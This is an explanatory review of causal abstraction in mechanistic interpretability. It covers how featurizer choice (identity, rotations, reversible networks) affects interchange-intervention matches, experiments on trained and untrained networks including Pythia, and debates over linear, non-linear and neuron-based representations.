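The child will succeed only if she assigns the new objects to the representations she already uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore think it matters how a system implements an algorithm. The algorithm's variables can guide predictions about new inputs if they correspond to features native to the way the system works, but there is little hope of that otherwise. They suggest this might justify the usual preference for linear maps.

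Some evidence supports the connection. In a 2025 study that Geiger, Harding and Icard cite, Jing Huang and colleagues used only linear featurizers and found that the variables they located helped to predict how models would behave on variants of a task. For example, a model that can say whether a price lies between two limits may be asked the question in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already had. There are also signs that networks tend to learn compact solutions, and that some replace memorised answers with a general algorithm during training. This is a reason to look for simple algorithms, but it does not establish which featurizers to use in the search.

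### What an explanation would have to predict

Every algorithm for the task gives the correct answer on an ordinary run, so predicting the network's answers to new inputs can't distinguish between rival algorithms where the network succeeds. To tell them apart, a researcher has to freeze the featurizer, apply it to inputs not used to fit it, and predict either the effect of a patch or which inputs the network will get wrong. Huang and colleagues predicted which inputs the network would get wrong, and Sutter and colleagues tried predicting the effects of patches with names that their featurizer had not seen in training.

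The network that compares two bits, with hidden units h₁ = 2b₁ − 1 and h₂ = 2b₂ − 1, shows what such a test can achieve. If we give it noisy bits, such as 0.9 for 1 and 0.2 for 0, the hidden units take the values 0.8 and −0.6. The answer depends only on their signs, so it is still correct.

The lookup-table featurizer that gave the equality algorithm a perfect score on the original four inputs leaves almost every other point unchanged. When base and source are both noisy, it changes neither, so patching its first feature is the same as patching h₁. The network's output then always matches the first-bit algorithm's. If all four combinations of bits are equally common, it matches the equality algorithm's only half the time, which is no better than chance.

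A more compact featurizer passes the same test:

- f₁ = h₁ if h₂ is zero or positive, and −h₁ if h₂ is negative
- f₂ = h₂

This map is its own inverse, and f₁ is positive exactly when the two bits are equal. For example, the base (1,1) has hidden state (1,1), and the noisy source (0.9, 0.2) has hidden state (0.8, −0.6) and an f₁ of −0.8. Patching the source's f₁ into the base gives the hidden state (−0.8, 1), and the network outputs "unequal", as the equality algorithm requires. The output also matches the algorithm for any other base and source, noisy or not.

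Both algorithms now generalise perfectly, the first-bit algorithm with the plain units and the equality algorithm with the sign flip. Most people would still prefer the first-bit algorithm, but generalisation to new inputs can't justify that preference. If it is justified, the reason is presumably that the sign flip compares the bits itself. Testing on new inputs catches a featurizer that has memorised its answers, but it can miss one that is simple enough to compute the variable itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard also want explanations to cover how a system learns and adapts. This requirement might distinguish the two algorithms, but testing it would take experiments on retraining as well as patching.

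### A puzzle about untested inputs

An abstraction can mislead even without an elaborate featurizer. A LessWrong forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes a model with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, that are always equal. The model copies X₁ to an intermediate variable and from there to the output, while X₂ has no effect on the output. The proposed abstraction is a chain of three variables, each a copy of the one before.

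Suppose we match the start of the chain to X₂, which is the wrong input. The abstraction still holds on (0,0) and (1,1), even when we override the intermediate variable. If we set that variable to 1 on (0,0), both models output 1. The mistake appears only outside the tested inputs, such as on (1,0), where the chain starts from X₂ = 0 and predicts 0 but the model outputs 1. Requiring the maps to be linear would not prevent this mistake, because every map here just copies a value, which is already a linear operation.

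One reply pointed out that this can happen to any abstraction. For any list of tested inputs, we can construct a second model that behaves identically on the list and differently on the next input. The post's author agreed and said that people in the field should think more about which assumptions would rule this out. Another reply defended explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs, because networks often learn mechanisms that work most of the time. It proposed that each explanation should state its range, which in this case would be the inputs where X₁ = X₂.

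The author accepted that this condition would make the predictions correct, but denied that it would make the explanation good. On (1,1) the output is 1 because of X₁, and an explanation that credits X₂ is wrong about the mechanism even if nobody ever tries (1,0). This view is more demanding than that of Geiger, Harding and Icard, who object to a bad mapping mainly because it predicts badly. The difference hardly matters in a small model, where anyone can run (1,0), but it matters more in a language model if two properties of a text almost always occur together.

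### Which changes count as interventions

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, raise the more basic problem of how to tell whether an action in the world carries out a given intervention in a model. They illustrate it with an invented dialogue. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia objects that he has intervened on A as well. When he tries again and gets the result she predicted, she takes this as proof that she was right.

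No result could have proved Sofia wrong. Someone who thought that B causes A would have predicted that A's average rises from 0 to 2.5, and could have dismissed Omar's last result as an intervention on both quantities. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if we interpret actions in Sofia's way, every causal model that fits the ordinary data is valid, so no experiment can refute it. They also prove that four reasonable requirements together force this circular interpretation on us, at least for actions that change the data:

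- An action with exactly the effects of some intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model covers.
- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables does not count as an intervention.

Anyone who wants a testable model must therefore give up at least one of them. One option is to count only the simplest action that produces the intended change. If the participants in a study of smoking also took up exercise to protect their hearts, the study would not show the effect of smoking, and this rule would exclude those participants. But the rule needs a measure of how simple an action is, which the model cannot provide.

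Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction usually leads to an infinite regress. It defines interventions on the high-level model through interventions on the low-level one, but identifying the low-level interventions seems to require a model at a still lower level. An exact abstraction also does not guarantee correct predictions about actions. Suppose a system holds a number from 1 to 4, all equally likely, and we re-describe it as two independent binary digits. This satisfies one of Beckers and Halpern's definitions of abstraction. But setting the number to 1 fixes both digits at 0, so someone who treated this as an intervention on the second digit alone would wrongly expect the first to stay random.

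They make an exception for neural networks, where it is clear what overwriting an activation means, so the regress stops there.

The exception is less secure for features than for activations. A featurizer determines which changes to the activations count as setting a variable. If a researcher may choose any featurizer and picks the one that makes the network match the algorithm, the changes that count are those with the predicted effect, as under Sofia's rule. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that in ordinary science, protocols and background knowledge limit what counts as a given intervention. Choosing the class of featurizers in advance and testing a frozen featurizer on new inputs could set similar limits for networks.

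### Where the two sides agree

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is not enough for mechanistic interpretability, because it is vacuous without assumptions about how networks encode information. Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction, but also write that implementation, as they define it, "is not enough" to predict what a system will do in new situations. Both groups accept the theorem and think that useful explanations require restricting the choice of featurizer.

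The remaining disagreement is partly about words. Sutter and colleagues call a match under an unrestricted featurizer uninformative, while Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, even though the match may be a poor guide to the network's behaviour. They also differ on where the restriction on featurizers should come from. Sutter and colleagues look to facts about how networks encode information, but for Geiger, Harding and Icard it also depends on the purpose of the explanation. A featurizer good enough to control a network on familiar inputs may be no use for predicting its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. They also expect that the right restriction for brains may be quite different from the one for artificial networks.

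## Experiments with non-linear maps on trained and untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable featurizer exists, but not that a researcher can find it by training or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested both, using small networks built for one task and language models of up to 410 million parameters. They also ran tests on untrained networks, which cannot have learned any algorithm.

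### The featurizers

The experiments used three classes of featurizer. The first is the identity map, which leaves the units as they are, and a greedy search assigns units to the algorithm's variables one at a time. The second is orthogonal matrices, which are rotations that may include a reflection, as in ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS). The third is reversible residual networks (RevNets), which are neural networks with an exact inverse.

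A RevNet layer splits the activations into two halves, a and b, and computes

- a′ = a + F(b)
- b′ = b + G(a′)

To undo this, we compute b = b′ − G(a′) and then a = a′ − F(b). For example, if F squares its input and G doubles it, the pair (3, 2) becomes (7, 16). We recover the original pair by computing 16 − 14 = 2 and then 7 − 4 = 3. F and G don't need to be invertible, so they can be small neural networks. Making these networks wider or stacking more layers makes the featurizer more flexible.

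Sutter and colleagues trained the rotations and RevNets with the usual DAS objective while the network stayed frozen. They measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out interventions.

### Hierarchical equality

The first network had three layers of 16 units and solved the hierarchical equality task more than 99 per cent of the time. Each of the four objects was a list of four random numbers. For each algorithm, Sutter and colleagues trained the featurizers on 1,280,000 interventions and tested them on another 10,000.

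With rotations, IIA for the two equality checks fell substantially by the third layer, much as Geiger and colleagues had found, but IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers with a ten-layer RevNet. The same happened with the coarser algorithm that checks only the first pair.

The third layer may still store the checks in a form that no rotation can isolate, or the RevNet may be computing them itself. Results on untrained networks show that the second explanation is a real possibility. The most flexible RevNet exceeded 80 per cent IIA on the first layer of a randomly initialised network, where guessing would give about 50. This was the best of five runs, with eight dimensions for each variable. The later layers of untrained networks were even easier to match than the first. As training went on, simpler featurizers also began to score well.

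The RevNet can't have reached 80 per cent by memorising its training examples, because the test objects were new random numbers. It must have learned a fairly general way to compare two objects from a random layer's scrambled encoding of them. Like the sign flip in the two-bit network, such a featurizer computes the variable itself, so testing on ordinary held-out data can't reveal the problem.

More flexible maps also raised IIA on the trained network. With one-layer RevNets, IIA rose as Sutter and colleagues widened the inner networks from 1 unit to 16 and gave each variable more dimensions.

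### An algorithm that stayed at chance

The third algorithm copies the first object and does everything else in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every class of featurizer, although the theorem suggests that a perfect match should be possible.

Sutter and colleagues think the RevNet was too small. Its IIA was at most 55 per cent even on the 1,280,000 interventions used to train it, so it had not learned a rule that covered them. When they cut the training set to 1,000 interventions, its IIA on those rose to more than 99 per cent, apparently because it could memorise that many.

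This may have been so hard because all four of the source object's numbers have to survive the patch, since the right answer then depends on whether the source's first object equals the base's second object. A patch of an equality check only has to carry a yes or a no. The trained network also places inputs that agree on both equality checks very close together, which makes the individual objects hard to recover. Sutter and colleagues found a partial match with this algorithm during the first half of training, mostly in the third layer, but it faded in the second half.

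The network probably doesn't copy the first object, but the low score is not good evidence of this. The same kind of featurizer also found two equality checks in networks that had never learned to make them. Whether a RevNet finds a variable depends on how hard the variable is to compute from the activations, and a network may not use a variable that is easy to compute.

### Networks with a known algorithm

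For an ordinary trained network, nobody knows for certain which algorithm is the right one. Sutter and colleagues got around this by training networks to use an algorithm of their choice. The task has three pairs of objects. Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ record whether the first, second and third pairs are equal. The answer is "true" if E₁ and E₂ both hold, or if E₂ and E₃ both hold. They considered two algorithms:

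- And-Or-And computes "E₁ and E₂" and "E₂ and E₃", and answers "true" if either holds.
- And-Or computes E₂ and "E₁ or E₃", and answers "true" if both hold.

The two algorithms always give the same output on ordinary inputs. Sutter and colleagues built one of them into a network. They assigned each of that algorithm's variables 12 of the 24 units in the second layer, and trained the network so that patching those units had the effect the algorithm predicted. They then froze the network and tested it against both algorithms. The table gives IIA in the second layer.

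| Algorithm built in | Featurizer | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Identity or rotation | Perfect | About 75% |
| And-Or-And | RevNet | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| And-Or | Identity or rotation | About 65% | Perfect |
| And-Or | RevNet | Perfect | Perfect |

The simpler featurizers identified the right algorithm both times, but the RevNet could not distinguish the two algorithms. We should expect the identity map to do well here, since training put the variables in separate units.

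The RevNet succeeds with the wrong algorithm by using information that the network's learned algorithm does not need. In a network built to use And-Or-And, both variables are false when the second pair is unequal, whatever the other pairs are. Under And-Or, though, patching in a true value for E₂ should change the answer to "true" if the first or third pair is equal, and leave it at "false" otherwise. A featurizer can only get this right if the layer still contains traces of E₁ and E₃. The RevNet can detect these traces and change the output accordingly.

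For networks trained normally on this task, the choice of featurizer changed which algorithm looked better. Rotations favoured And-Or, and in later layers their IIA for And-Or-And fell towards 50 per cent. One-layer RevNets favoured And-Or-And in the second layer. They matched it almost perfectly with only four hidden units, but did not match And-Or perfectly at any width. Ten-layer RevNets matched both algorithms almost everywhere. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the network may have encoded And-Or-And simply at first and non-linearly later.

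### Indirect objects in Pythia

Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, on the indirect object task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small.

Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names, with A for the first name and B for the second. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the order including the answer is ABBA, so the algorithm outputs A, "Mary". If Mary gave the drink instead, the order would be ABAB and the output would be B, "John". If the base is the sentence in which John gives the drink and the source is an ABAB sentence about Alice and Tom, patching the variable should change the base's answer to "John". Copying the source's answer would give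 "Tom".

The researchers patched a middle layer of each model, replaced half of the feature dimensions in each intervention, and trained each featurizer for two passes over a million interventions. Only the two larger of the four models had learned the task, but RevNets reached 100 per cent IIA on the untrained versions of all four.

A model can score 100 per cent on a task it can't do because every test case includes a patch, and the RevNet has learned to turn the patched features into a hidden state from which the model happens to output the right name.

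The fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters had lower IIA than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suspect that these small models deteriorate late in training, so that their hidden states concentrate along a few directions and are harder for the RevNet to decode. If so, IIA reflected how accessible the information was, since neither version could do the task.

Low scores were also hard to interpret because the featurizers often made no progress for a long time and then improved abruptly. On the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the loss was flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. Someone who had stopped training at step 5,000 would have reported no match. The smallest models also needed higher numerical precision and a different learning rate.

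Sutter and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on five versions of the largest model, each trained from a different random seed. One version never learned the task. Another learned it, but they could not find a featurizer that matched the model to the algorithm, probably because they had not tuned the featurizer's training enough. They found perfect matches for the other three. All the Pythia experiments, including the tuning, took only about 30 hours on a single A100 chip.

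### How the scores change during training

The saved copies of the 410-million-parameter model show how each featurizer's score changed during training. The model started to get the task right around step 3,000.

| Featurizer | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including before training |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
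| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Rotation | Close to perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's own accuracy |

Sutter and colleagues suggest that the dip occurred because the model was mostly predicting common words at that point, regardless of context, so its hidden states had little influence on the output.

The eight-layer RevNet's scores alone do not show whether or when the model learned the task, but the rotation's scores do. The RevNet needed for a perfect match also got smaller as training went on, which suggests that training made the order of the names easier to read from the hidden states. A study that reports only its best featurizer would miss this.

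### New names

In the main experiments, the training and test sets shared no sentences but used the same names. In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with no names in common between the two sets, using rotations and 8- and 16-layer RevNets.

| Model | Featurizer | Same names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | RevNet | Perfect | No match |
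| Fully trained | RevNet | Perfect | Perfect |
| Fully trained | Rotation | Near-perfect | Reasonably high |

On names the RevNet had not seen in training, its perfect match with the untrained model disappeared, presumably because it had learned to recognise the hidden states that particular names produce. On the trained model, the RevNet carried over perfectly to new names and did better than the rotation. The paper's discussion mentions only the failure on the untrained model, which could give the impression that non-linear featurizers never carry over to new names.

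These results give some support to Geiger, Harding and Icard's appeal to generalisation. A random split of the sentences could not distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that had learned nothing, but a change of names could. Not every change to the test data is enough, though. In the hierarchical equality experiments, every test object was new, and the RevNet still scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network.

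The perfect score on the trained model is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Sutter and colleagues tested only one algorithm on this task. The algorithm's variable is plausible because it depends on the position of the repeated name, which GPT-2 small also uses. But the experiment doesn't show whether a wrong algorithm would also have passed the test with new names. Testing a rival algorithm on the same split would have been more informative than getting a second perfect score with the same algorithm.

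### Untrained networks as a control

Geiger and colleagues and CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, had already used untrained networks as a check and reported some above-chance scores on them. CausalGym also adapted a control from probing research that measures how much of a method's success could come from memorising. Sutter and colleagues achieved perfect scores on untrained networks by making the featurizer more flexible.

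Testing an untrained network as a control takes little extra work and can show that a score means little. In the indirect object task, an eight-layer RevNet scores about the same before and after the language model is trained, so its score is not evidence of what the model learned. The control is less useful for choosing between two algorithms that a trained network might use. The RevNet matched trained networks with a built-in algorithm to the wrong algorithm, so a researcher also needs to test rival algorithms.

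Sutter and colleagues lean towards the view that Pythia encodes the order of the names linearly, because the rotation's IIA followed the model's accuracy so closely. They admit they can't turn this intuition into an argument. The rotation's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may partly learn the task on its own.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues reported spurious linear matches in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Comparing the trained model with an untrained one might not reveal these matches, because each uses a direction that controls the trained model's output.

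## Whether networks represent variables linearly

Sutter and colleagues want researchers to choose featurizers based on facts about how networks encode information. If networks encode their variables linearly, a researcher who searches only over rotations can find them, and the existence of non-linear maps matters little in practice. If they don't, restricting the search to rotations is merely convenient and will hide some of what a network computes.

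### Three hypotheses

Sutter and colleagues distinguish three views of where a network keeps the information about a variable:

- The privileged bases hypothesis: in individual units (neurons), so that different variables occupy different neurons.
- The linear representation hypothesis: in linear subspaces of a layer's activations, which may be lines, planes or larger spaces and need not line up with the neurons.
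- The non-linear representation hypothesis: possibly in arbitrary non-linear structures, which no rotation can separate.

Their experiments use the identity map, rotations and reversible networks (RevNets) to represent these three views. Each view includes the one before it, since a neuron's axis is one direction among many and a linear subspace is a special case of a general one. The non-linear hypothesis is only that networks may encode concepts non-linearly, so it is hard to see what could refute it. The linear hypothesis can be refuted, at least in what Smith (2024) called its strong form, that networks encode all concepts linearly. Few dispute the weak form, that networks encode some concepts linearly, but only the strong form would justify using linear featurizers alone.

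The best argument for treating individual neurons as the units of representation is that a network applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately. ReLU, for example, sets negative activations to zero, so (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), and this rule is simple only in the neurons' own coordinates. Some indirect evidence also supports this view, such as the single neuron with a recognisable meaning that Andrej Karpathy found in a language model in 2015. The argument is weaker for a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, because no non-linear function acts on its coordinates separately.

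The argument for linear subspaces is that later layers can easily use variables stored in them. Every neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, and a single weighted sum can read a variable that lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that neuroscientists rely on similar reasoning when they fit linear maps to brain recordings. A language model scores each token by a weighted sum of its final state, so the answer has to be linearly readable from that state. But intermediate variables don't have to be linearly readable, because a later layer could decode them before using them.

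Sutter and colleagues argue that networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no reason in advance to expect everything inside them to be linear. A non-linear code can also use fewer dimensions. For example, the number 472 stores three digits along one dimension, so the tens digit has no direction of its own.

### Circles and helices

Some of the best-known evidence against linearity counts only against the narrower claim that each variable has a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need several dimensions. They found that the days of the week and the months of the year each lie on a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for modular addition, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

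Suppose a model places day k at (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), with Monday as day 0. The first coordinate alone can't identify the day, because it is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, but the two coordinates together can. A rotation can align two features with the plane that contains the circle, and patching those two features then replaces the whole day. Later layers can also read the day linearly. For example, a sum of the coordinates weighted by Tuesday's coordinates is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and negative for every other day. Only the angle around the circle is a non-linear function of the activations.

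The same goes for the helix that Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported for numbers in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). The simplest helix of this kind places the number n at (n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)). The first coordinate grows with n, and the other two repeat every ten numbers, so they encode the last digit. Although the helix is curved, it lies in a three-dimensional linear subspace.

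Sutter and colleagues cite both findings as evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, although both findings fit the paper's own definition of the linear hypothesis. Chris Olah of Anthropic argued in 2024 that the important part of the hypothesis is that features are linear, not that they are one-dimensional. This reading makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. A whole layer is also a linear subspace, and patching all of it copies everything, so a linear match is informative only if the subspace leaves out most of what the layer contains.

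In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether the points between the weekdays mean anything. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each day, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the activations along it at layer 2. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly in between. The later layers were least sensitive to small changes along seven spokes, one through each weekday.

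Engels and colleagues reported that the circle of weekdays reflects continuous time, with late hours shifting a day towards the next one. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock hours. They found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving the representation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for events such as a train's departure, whereas moving it in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

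For causal abstraction, the seven directions representing the days of the week still support linearity, since an interchange intervention only copies a representation of a day that some input produced. Steering can fail, however, because a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday may not represent anything.

### The Othello board

A search for a linear representation can also fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong variable. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a GPT model on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and reported that it represented the board non-linearly. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation in the same kind of model by checking whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white.

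Let m be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece's colour is then m × p, with 1 for black and −1 for white. If a layer encodes m and p linearly, along separate directions, no weighted sum of its activations gives their product, so the colour looks non-linear. The equality of two bits has the same form, which is why only a non-linear featurizer could find it in the two-bit network.

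### Onion representations

The clearest counterexample to the strong hypothesis comes from small recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks of gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. These networks read one symbol at a time and store everything in a single hidden state, so when the signal to repeat arrives, they must reproduce the sequence from that state alone.

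Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace. They tested this with a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that learned both a rotation and which dimensions belonged to which position. Suppose the target sequence is "b d a c". The base sequence matches it in positions 2 and 4 and has random symbols elsewhere, while the source sequence matches it in positions 1 and 3. If the patch carries over only positions 1 and 3 from the source to the base, the network should output "b d a c".

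The table gives the percentage of sequences that came out exactly right, averaged over five runs.

| Units in the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Linear subspace for each symbol's position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
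| Onion intervention | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Separate subspaces for each position worked only in the two largest networks. A simple linear code, with a dimension for each of the 30 symbols at each of the nine positions, would need 270 dimensions, and only those two networks have that many. But more compact linear codes exist, so a lack of dimensions doesn't fully explain the result. Csordás and colleagues also tried using pairs of neighbouring symbols as the variables, which explained the medium-sized networks but not the two smallest.

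The gates gave them the next idea. In a GRU, gates control how much of each new input enters the hidden state. In the 1,024-unit network, they closed sharply at different times, so that each group of units kept a different position. In the 64-unit network, they all closed gradually together, so each symbol entered at a smaller scale than the last. This suggests a hidden state of roughly the form

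h = s₁e(i₁) + s₂e(i₂) + s₃e(i₃) + …,

where e(i) is a vector for symbol i and sⱼ is the scale for position j. The scales work like the hundreds, tens and units of 472. Every position uses the same set of directions, so no direction belongs to one position alone, and reading a symbol means peeling off the larger ones first, like the layers of an onion.

To replace symbol A with symbol B at position j, Csordás and colleagues computed h′ = h + sⱼ(e(B) − e(A)), using vectors e and scales s they learned from the frozen network. This worked 83 and 87 per cent of the time in the two smallest networks, where rotations had failed almost completely.

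The onion intervention also scored 94 per cent in the largest network, even though linear subspaces explain that network perfectly. Its success therefore does not show that a network lacks linear subspaces, and the argument that the smallest networks lack them also depends on the failure of the rotations. All of these networks are tiny, and their task requires them to store a whole sequence in one vector. A transformer keeps a separate state for each token and can attend to all of them, so an onion code is less necessary there.

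### Pretrained language models

In August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that there was no known example of a causal variable realised by a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This still seems to be true. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) argues against the hypothesis but sorts the earlier counterexamples in much the same way as they do, since weekday circles are linearly readable and the onion networks are not obviously like language models.

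Hewitt's own experiments come closest to a counterexample. They target two principles that Olah set out in 2024, that a model represents two features together by adding their vectors and that a longer vector means a stronger feature. Hewitt trained one steering vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending on which of four multipliers scales it. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer towards different tasks but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third.

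These results show that later layers can respond to a direction very non-linearly, but not that a model stores any variable this way. Gradient descent constructed the vectors and may have pushed the activations to values that no input would produce. Hewitt anticipates this objection and replies that averages of activations and sparse autoencoder directions are odd objects too. Anyone who thinks some vectors are more natural should define what that means.

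Causal abstraction provides only part of a definition, because interchange interventions take each feature's value from a real input but can combine those values in ways that no real input does.

The lack of a known counterexample is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and several other subjects, and point out that all of them tacitly assume that linear maps can find the relevant variables. In such studies, a variable with a non-linear encoding would get a disappointing score, as the carry in two-digit addition did, and researchers would struggle to distinguish it from a variable the model doesn't use.

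### The case for neurons

In late 2026, several researchers revived the idea that neurons are the right units of analysis. The field had largely moved on to sparse autoencoders because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons represents unrelated features in the same neurons.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers have misread this evidence. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) had one main job. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

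Cammarata argues that most of the apparent mixtures each grew out of a single concept. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

Whether a neuron represents one thing also depends on whether we look at its inputs or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

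Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports the claim with ablations on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks (experts). Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given short written descriptions of the neurons, a second model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

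*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, reports a similar test on 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has one clear role, a 286,000-part explanation of a single token is not a simple algorithm. The reply does not yet test Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent.

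This research concerns a slightly different question from the one causal abstraction raises. It suggests that each neuron has few roles, whereas the privileged bases hypothesis requires each variable to have its own neurons. A variable could still be spread over hundreds of neurons with one role each, and Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed. The main results also come from descriptions and ablations, not from patching the variables of a proposed algorithm.

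The neuron view and the linear view may both be right, in different parts of a transformer. The neurons in question belong to the MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and output vector wᵢ, the layer adds

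a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + ….

A feature that is a single neuron inside the MLP layer is a direction in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026) takes a similar view in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* and expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If so, a researcher might need no featurizer inside an MLP layer but would need a linear one in the residual stream. A rotation might not be enough there, because it produces only as many features as there are dimensions, and superposition means there are more.

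### Can a linear method test linearity?

Causal abstraction is a circular test of these hypotheses, because each class of featurizers already assumes one of them. Many successes with rotations, which assume linearity, therefore do not rule out non-linear representations.

The reasoning is not completely circular, because a linear search can fail. Csordás and colleagues knew that the hidden state contained the whole sequence, since the network later repeated it. They showed that DAS could find linear subspaces in equally small networks of a different design, so the method was not at fault. They also tried another variable, the pairs, before rejecting a linear account. The Othello studies show why that step is needed.

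They then proposed a non-linear code with a fixed form, which had far less freedom than a RevNet to fit whatever they wanted. This seems a better way to look for non-linear variables in language models than making the featurizer ever more flexible. It does depend on someone having the right idea about the code, which in this case came from looking at the gates.

The Pythia training curves, in which the rotation's score rose with the model's accuracy, are only limited evidence that the network represents variables linearly. Small RevNets also reached perfect scores only later in training, so the curves distinguish weak featurizers from powerful ones. A mildly non-linear encoding could have produced much the same pattern.

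## How restricted maps can still give false or rival explanations

A linear featurizer cannot act as the kind of lookup table that lets an unrestricted featurizer match almost any algorithm. Restricting the search to linear maps therefore rules out the most extreme false matches, whether or not networks represent everything linearly. But researchers have found misleading matches that use only a single direction in a layer, and incompatible explanations of the same network even when searching only over whole neurons.

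### Patching along a mixed direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching one direction can change a network's answer by a route the network never uses. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is −1 or 1 depending on some property of the input, but no later part of the network reads it. The second is 0 on every input, but the answer would change if it rose to 1. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Patching either unit alone does nothing, because nothing reads the first and the second is 0 on both the base and source inputs.

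Patching along the diagonal between them does have an effect. If the base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), their positions along the direction (1, 1)/√2 are −0.71 and 0.71. The patch moves the base by 1.41 along the diagonal, which adds 1 to each unit and gives (0, 1). The dormant unit is now 1, so the answer changes. The patch itself created this connection between the property and the answer, but the result makes it look as if the network uses the property to choose its answer.

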